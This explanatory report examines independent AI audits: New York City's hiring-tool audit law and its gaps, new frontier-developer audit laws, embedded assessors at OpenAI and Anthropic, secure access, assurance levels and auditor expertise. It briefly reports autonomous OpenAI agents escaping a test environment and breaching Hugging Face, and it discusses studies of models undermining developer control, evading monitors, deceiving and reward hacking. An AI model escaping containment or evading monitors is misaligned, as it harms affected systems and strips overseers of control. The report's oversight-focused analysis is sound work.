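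In the same example, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths test. The tool selected seven of only 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. This prevents false alarms based on a handful of people, but auditors may never report a ratio for a group that is small at most employers.

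When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of that group scoring above the median for all applicants. Employers may use a much higher cut-off. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of those are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

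An auditor can do all this with a table of applicants and outcomes, without submitting a CV to the tool. Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculations cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit that met every requirement could miss the age and disability discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

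Local Law 144 also does not set a minimum impact ratio. The department's worked example of a scoring tool includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law would allow an employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so someone could use the published figure as evidence against the employer in court.

To count as independent, an auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These conditions exclude the vendor's own staff but still allow the employer to choose and pay the auditor.

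### Why the compliance rate is unknown

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the published audits in late 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

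These 95% of employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could both use Workday's label of "strong" or "low", and only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave the label. Outsiders cannot see that weight, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation or legal. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

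Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, but there is good reason to suspect that employers held back worse audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

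For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

That figure is much higher than nine in 386 partly because it counts audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, while the other counts individual ratios. An audit that covers both sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and all their combinations contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. The two samples also differ. Neither figure measures how common discrimination is, because a low ratio may come from a very small group and the worst audits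 may be missing.

The data behind the audits had problems too. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group. If the tool selected $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants, and $x$ more people of unknown background might belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between

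$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The department's example mentions 250 people of unknown race or sex. Applying the formula to its figures for Black applicants, and holding the white selection rate at 51.7%, gives these results:

| Assumption about the 250 people | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, in line with the known applicants, and the tool selected none | 39.7% | 0.77 |
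| All are Black, and the tool selected none | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected every one | 65.6% | 1.27 |

The last two rows are extremes that would hardly ever occur, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own bounds. Under their extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, which would still change the verdict on many tools.

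About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit revealed nothing about the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

Local Law 144 led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The city relied on complaints to find violations, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their 2024 study. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them and cannot tell whether the law covers it, so the lack of known complaints does not mean that they were satisfied.

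The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, so some people who tried to complain may not have succeeded. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

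This is one of the few direct comparisons of two groups checking the same AI audits, and their results differed greatly. The Comptroller's staff worked from the same published documents, so access cannot explain the difference. Procedure and expertise probably explain it, though the 17 were potential violations and investigation might not confirm them all.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools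 before the department contacts them. Employers may therefore face closer scrutiny than in the law's first two years, but they still judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

### Audit duties for AI developers

Newer measures apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, and they deal mainly with catastrophic risks and not with fairness in hiring. They differ greatly in legal force. As of early December 2026, the main ones were:

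| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Disclosure of safety practices, with checks by state bodies |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | A process for setting audit standards, and a register of AI auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | A study of how to license auditors |
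| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluations, with exceptions |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor for each of six companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Independent audits of the largest developers |

Of the state laws in the table, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo regular independent audits. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of the Illinois bill, says California's AB 1405 prohibits anyone who is not on the state register from offering or conducting an AI audit. The effect on volunteers and academics will depend on what counts as an audit.

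According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's better-known law, SB 53, instead relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what they report. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The approach suits a field in which companies hold most of the expertise, but its value depends on whether the state can recognise weak claims.

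The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign still has to comply with the Act, but can show this another way.

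Congress has not passed a federal audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory third-party audits for the largest developers, and that this was the first time it had backed such a requirement at the federal level. The bill's sponsor has since revised it. Mandatory audits would still need reliable tests, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

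The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance.

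These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

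## Access by agreement, and the auditor's independence

An auditor who works by agreement gets whatever access the contract allows, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms. But in November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the conditions of a six-week pilot inside OpenAI.

### What an agreement settles

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). From early December, Transluce staff can query a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and written arguments that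 the models are safe.

Because the assessors see only "selected" tests, OpenAI could open just its best ones and leave them with too good an opinion of the rest. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. It also approves each member of Transluce's team after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

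Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives the complete report, so it would learn of a problem in one of those models, but the public would not, even if it were the worst problem found.

### Two companies, two arrangements

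A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

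OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November. It had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but the new assessors can also examine how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to two of the new assessors' agreements with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
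|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models undermine their developer's control, and whether monitors would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
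| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo Research also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

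METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI and METR agree on which run to examine and what METR may see, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. The second, so far agreed only in outline, would test OpenAI's monitoring.

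The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. In the terms used for other audits, Goodfire is closer to a second-party auditor. The other three have a better claim to be third parties because they choose many of their own questions and publish their own conclusions.

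In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

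Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a fuller private one. METR reviewed two sections of it under very different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone. The reviewers had taken it on before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

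Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reading just one private document, with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

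To review the section on AI that automates research, METR had access to the private report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have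 guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

In November METR published its own estimate. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR acknowledges often had several plausible interpretations.

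In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to depending on private judgement in this way. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while the evidence stays hidden. This is a serious objection to the November assessment, because other researchers cannot look for a better interpretation of data they have not seen.

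An auditor who sees both the full and redacted versions of a report can at least judge whether the company is hiding bad news. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, and found the redactions justified on balance. Such a review helps readers decide whether to trust the company, but it doesn't let anyone else check the conclusion.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

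An outside inquiry into a serious incident had much tighter limits. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

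The last restriction probably harmed the investigation most. An investigator can establish what the agents did from the logs, but someone has to run the model to find out how readily it would do the same again, or whether a different instruction would have stopped it. Fixing the questions in advance also makes it hard to follow up on surprises, which is much of an investigator's job.

The inquiry was also small, with three people working for six days, or 18 person-days. Apollo's six people have roughly 500 person-days over four months if they work full time.

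OpenAI had little legal pressure to allow more. Goyal and colleagues explain that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". Lawmakers still wanted to know what had happened. At a Senate hearing in September, METR's president argued that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

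Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the incident shows why outsiders should be present during development. Tests of the finished model, it argues, could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Companies often use models internally long before release, and the risk then depends partly on their monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is still valid.

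### Why companies limit access

Companies have several reasons to restrict outsiders' access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Training data and user conversations may contain personal information. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Engineers also have to spend time explaining the systems to embedded assessors.

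Auditors are plausible targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

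The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce to work out how outsiders could get access safely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. They sort the dangers into seven categories:

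- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities, for example by training an imitation on its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safety measures
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that outlasts the evaluation

The framework then rates each danger separately for each kind of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. Both METR incidents fit the framework, since the first involved a stolen key and the second began with an accidental exposure. Separate ratings are useful because a company's fear that its weights will be stolen is not, by itself, a reason to refuse an auditor a list of its internal tests.

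Hurel and colleagues match the dangers with safeguards and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. The general rules come from computer security: people should get only the access they need and lose it when the work ends, and those planning security should assume that someone will eventually break in. The severity ratings come from expert judgement, not a count of real incidents. Google supported the project. The framework does not try to define how much access an evaluator needs.

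Some of these safeguards are already in use. Transluce and Apollo work on site at OpenAI, so sensitive data can stay on the company's machines. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Staged disclosure goes further by giving different people different amounts of information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. The company's board would then receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one. An AI summary could omit important details, so auditors would need a way to check it against the originals.

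These methods make some refusals harder to defend. The Hugging Face investigators were already working at OpenAI's offices, so fear of theft does not fully explain why they could not query the main model there. The model had just broken out of a test, and OpenAI may have had a safety reason to keep it switched off, but a supervised session might have addressed that.

### Four levels of assurance

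Readers need to know how far such limits weaken an audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
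| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, taking still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A company could have excellent safeguards and still get only an AAL-1 audit because the auditor had to take its word for them, so the levels do not simply measure how good a company's safety is.

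Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to show that the weights on the machine it is inspecting are the ones customers use, that the logs are complete, and that the company is not running an undisclosed model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the weights, but they are not yet practical at scale. Proving that there is no undisclosed model is harder, because it requires a full account of the company's computing hardware.

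Even with all that, researchers cannot yet read a model's internals well enough to rule out a hidden objective. An audit at this level would also need people who understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance. They would have to keep checking, because a company may change its systems within days. Few organisations could staff such an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and the companies to pay for research and early trials.

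Based on the published terms, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because METR had extensive private data and used it to question the company's account. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because it covers one kind of test and depends on what OpenAI chooses to give access to.

### Who chooses, pays and can drop the auditor

An honest auditor may still hesitate to criticise a company that can end the work. The best evidence that this matters comes from the two-year trial of environmental audits in Gujarat, India, that Raji and colleagues cite. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The trial instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors reported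 more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The trial made all three reforms together, so it does not show that payment alone corrupted the audits. This matters for AI, where removing payment is the easiest of the three. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. METR is funded by donations, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. But OpenAI still chose its assessors and decides whether they can come back.

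The schedule of Transluce's pilot shows how this could cause trouble. Its staff start work in early December and finish in mid-January, and the larger assessment is due in early 2027, but its terms aren't settled. Transluce may therefore be writing a critical report while OpenAI decides how much access to offer next, which can affect what an assessor writes even if no one makes a threat.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected which redactions it contested and which unflattering claims it pressed. This admission is stronger evidence than a general warning about conflicts of interest, because METR took donations instead of fees and had a reputation for independence to protect.

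The prospect of being bought can also give an auditor's shareholders a reason to please the company it audits. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but that restriction would not cover a possible sale of the evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on waiting periods.

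Brundage and colleagues want the industry to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who did poor work. It would be modelled on the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Copying the Gujarat trial would be harder. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and the pool for AI may be small, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is also harder for a second auditor to repeat a judgement that the risk of misalignment is low than to remeasure the smoke from a chimney. For now, publishing the terms may be the most practical protection, because it lets outsiders notice when a company refuses a request or does not invite a critical assessor back.

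### Taking part without control

Auditors can also lack independence because someone else owns the equipment they need. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority (control over what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test requires). They examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025.

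African participants had a high degree of independence in only two projects, and in both they controlled the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran one, using a grant to pay for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. The other, SAfriSenti in South Africa, used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators. Where Africans led the design but depended on others for infrastructure, they had at most partial independence. IrokoBench, a set of tests for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing.

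More hardware would not always have helped. A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona used scans from hospitals in five African countries and lists ten African clinicians and researchers as co-authors for collecting images. No African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis, although the whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes to see whether poverty alone explained the pattern. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In the first exercise for which its role is documented, Kenya's institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the next, on AI agents, it designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran them, according to the reports,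 and the tasks were scored with the lead institutes' tools. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models either, so income cannot be the whole explanation.

The arrangement may have affected the results. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring system. The records are not enough to determine whether this division of work caused the errors, or whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role.

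The study is small, and its main finding is partly built into its definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a project without its own infrastructure was bound to score lower. Still, the distinction between design authority and control over infrastructure is useful for judging embedded assessors. Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests, but they run on OpenAI's devices for six weeks. By the standard Adan and colleagues apply to Kenya, Transluce has a good deal of design authority but very little control over infrastructure. It may be unable to repeat a test after publishing a critical report based on it.

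### A few insiders or many outsiders

Companies will not let hundreds of people read their training records, so only a few can have deep access. The alternative is to give many more people modest access and let them choose their own questions. Goyal and colleagues describe these as two ends of a spectrum.

A simple calculation shows what numbers can do. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and an outsider with an ordinary account has a 10% chance. If $k$ outsiders search independently, each with a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one finds it is

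$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Ten outsiders therefore have a 65% chance, slightly better than the insiders. But this assumes they try different things. If they all run the same published test, ten of them do little better than one. If the flaw appears only in an internal model or a training log, $p$ is zero and no number of outsiders will find it.

So the better choice depends on the flaw. Experiments on the value of access found that estimating a fairness gap takes many queries but little access to internals, which suits outsiders. Only someone allowed inside could use Anthropic's private figures on the speed of its research. Inside access is also needed to look for a model's attempts to undermine monitoring during training, as Apollo plans to do.

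Embedded assessors also cover few subjects. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors has announced that it will check whether a model rates job applicants differently by race or sex. A company that cited these assessors as proof of outside scrutiny would be overstating what they check.

Outsiders can also repeat each other's work, which embedded assessors cannot easily do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. If Transluce finds a problem in one of OpenAI's released models, it could publish the inputs that reveal it, and anyone with an account could try them. An outsider who noticed something odd could ask the embedded team to look for the cause. The present agreements do not set up such an exchange. Transluce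 says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to keep doing fully public research and support wider access for other researchers.

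## What expertise an audit needs

Access is of little use to an auditor who does not know what to test or how to interpret the results. An audit of AI outputs involves six main tasks, which call for different skills:

| Task | Typical question | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the standard | What must the system do, and how much failure is acceptable? | Law and ethics |
| Choose the cases | Which inputs resemble real use, and which could go badly wrong? | Knowledge of the field and of the people affected |
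| Run the tests | Did the right version of the system receive every input? | Software engineering and machine learning |
| Draw inferences | Could chance or the choice of cases explain the result? | Statistics |
| Judge harm | What could this output do to the person who receives it? | Knowledge of the context |
| Report | Can readers see what the auditor concluded and why? | Clear writing for the people who will act on it |

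Some audits need little of this expertise. New York City's rules for hiring tools specify what to calculate, so the auditor mainly needs a table of applicants and some arithmetic. Without such rules, the auditor has to do all six tasks.

### A medical chatbot in two languages

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines in English and Spanish. The hospital asks an auditor whether the advice is safe, and whether it is as safe in Spanish as in English.

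The chatbot could make the same number of mistakes in both languages and still be too dangerous to use. It can err by sending a healthy person to the emergency department or by telling someone with a heart attack to rest. Before testing starts, somebody has to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. Doctors can estimate the consequences, but the choice is ethical, and patients have a stake in it. A lawyer also has to work out which rules on medical devices, privacy and language services apply.

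Translating the English test questions into Spanish would miss some likely mistakes, though it is the quickest way to get Spanish questions. A parent who writes that a child is "intoxicado" may mean that the child ate something bad, but a chatbot that reads the word as "intoxicated" could give advice about alcohol. Someone translating from English might never think to use that word. Nurses who answer the hospital's phones know what patients ask, and Spanish-speaking patients know how they would word those questions.

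An engineer then has to send the questions to the version that patients use and record its settings. The chatbot may contain more than one model. If it translates Spanish questions into English, answers them and translates the answers back, testing only the middle step would miss translation errors.

An audit also needs statistical expertise. If 4% of English answers and 7% of Spanish answers are unsafe, an auditor needs about 900 questions in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for hiring tools. Someone without statistical training might write 30 questions and reword each one 30 times, but the resulting 900 messages, like the reworded CVs, are much weaker evidence than 900 separate questions.

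Someone also has to read the 1,800 answers, which takes 60 hours at two minutes each. Half of those hours require a clinician who reads Spanish well. Many answers can't be judged from a textbook. For example, advice to see a family doctor tomorrow may be fine for most patients but useless to someone who doesn't have a family doctor. If one clinician read all the English answers and a stricter one read all the Spanish answers, the difference between the readers could look like a difference between the languages.

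Finally, the developer needs the exact questions that failed, while the hospital's managers mainly need to know whether to switch off the Spanish version. A bilingual doctor with a degree in statistics could do much of this work alone, but a second reader would still have to check the doctor's judgement.

The specialists often have to work on the same evidence together. Davis and colleagues cite a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist reportedly had to spend hours side by side, reading every case the AI had got wrong. A data scientist can count the errors and look for patterns in them, but may not know which errors would change a patient's treatment.

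### Whom practitioners would involve

In October 2026 Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of 44 requirements for robustness audits. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. Then 128 practitioners rated those requirements from 1 to 5, and their comments led to a 44th, on models, data and services from outside suppliers. That requirement would apply to the hospital if its chatbot ran on another company's model.

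Six of the requirements concern the people who take part:

| Requirement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Train people for their role in the audit | 84% |
| Involve experts while planning the audit | 81% |
| Combine expertise from the relevant fields | 81% |
| Include different perspectives, among them those of affected people | 77% |
| Include an independent review | 76% |
| Decide who needs most involvement according to the risk | 72% |

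The requirement on planning exists because the most important decisions, on the scope, the tests and the pass mark, are made before testing starts. Spanish-speaking patients who joined the hospital's audit after that could comment on the results but could not add questions the planners had missed. Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to state how the lack of any needed skill limits their conclusions. Without a clinician who reads Spanish, the hospital's auditor should probably limit any conclusion about safety to the English answers.

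Respondents supported all 43 requirements they rated. Support ranged from 72% for deciding whom to involve (last row) to 88% for making audit tools compatible with existing software. Of the 128 respondents, 97 supported independent review, one more than the 96 needed for a requirement to count as "strongly supported".

This ranking may reflect who answered. The researchers recruited people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and many respondents were engineers or data scientists. About four in five had three years or less of experience assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 said they had worked specifically on robustness audits or assessments. The researchers did not set out to recruit patients, job applicants or others subject to AI decisions, who might have rated their own involvement higher. Deloitte, which sells services in this field, helped fund the research but had no role in its design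 or analysis.

Agreement in a survey also does not show that audits built this way find more problems. People can agree that an audit should include the relevant experts without having to pay for 60 hours of clinicians' time. Owotogbe and colleagues say the requirements still need testing in real audits. They suggest having several auditors examine the same system, some using the requirements and some not, and comparing what they find.

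### Expertise without independence

Davis and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 58 documents about audits that look beyond the model to how a system's components, users and surroundings work together. Developers, who often understand a system best, took part in 47% of the audits described, domain experts in 45% and end-users in 40%. On average, each document included three kinds of people in auditing roles.

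These audits drew on a wide range of expertise, but most lacked an independent external auditor. Nearly three-quarters were internal, and more than half of the documents did not define an auditor's role. Davis and colleagues think access may explain this, because developers and managers can reach the data and the model while outsiders often can't. Sharing the work among several people brings in more perspectives, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible for the conclusion.

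In American aviation, by contrast, Davis and colleagues explain that certification rules require outside auditors to complete training in the industry's quality standard and define what they do. Similar rules would still let AI auditors use insiders' knowledge. The hospital's auditor, for example, could ask the chatbot's developer how the translation works, check the answer against the logs and write the conclusion without the developer's help.

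The review describes the research literature better than the industry. About two-thirds of the documents it covered proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Its searches also date from November 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic made their current arrangements with outside assessors.

### Certifying auditors

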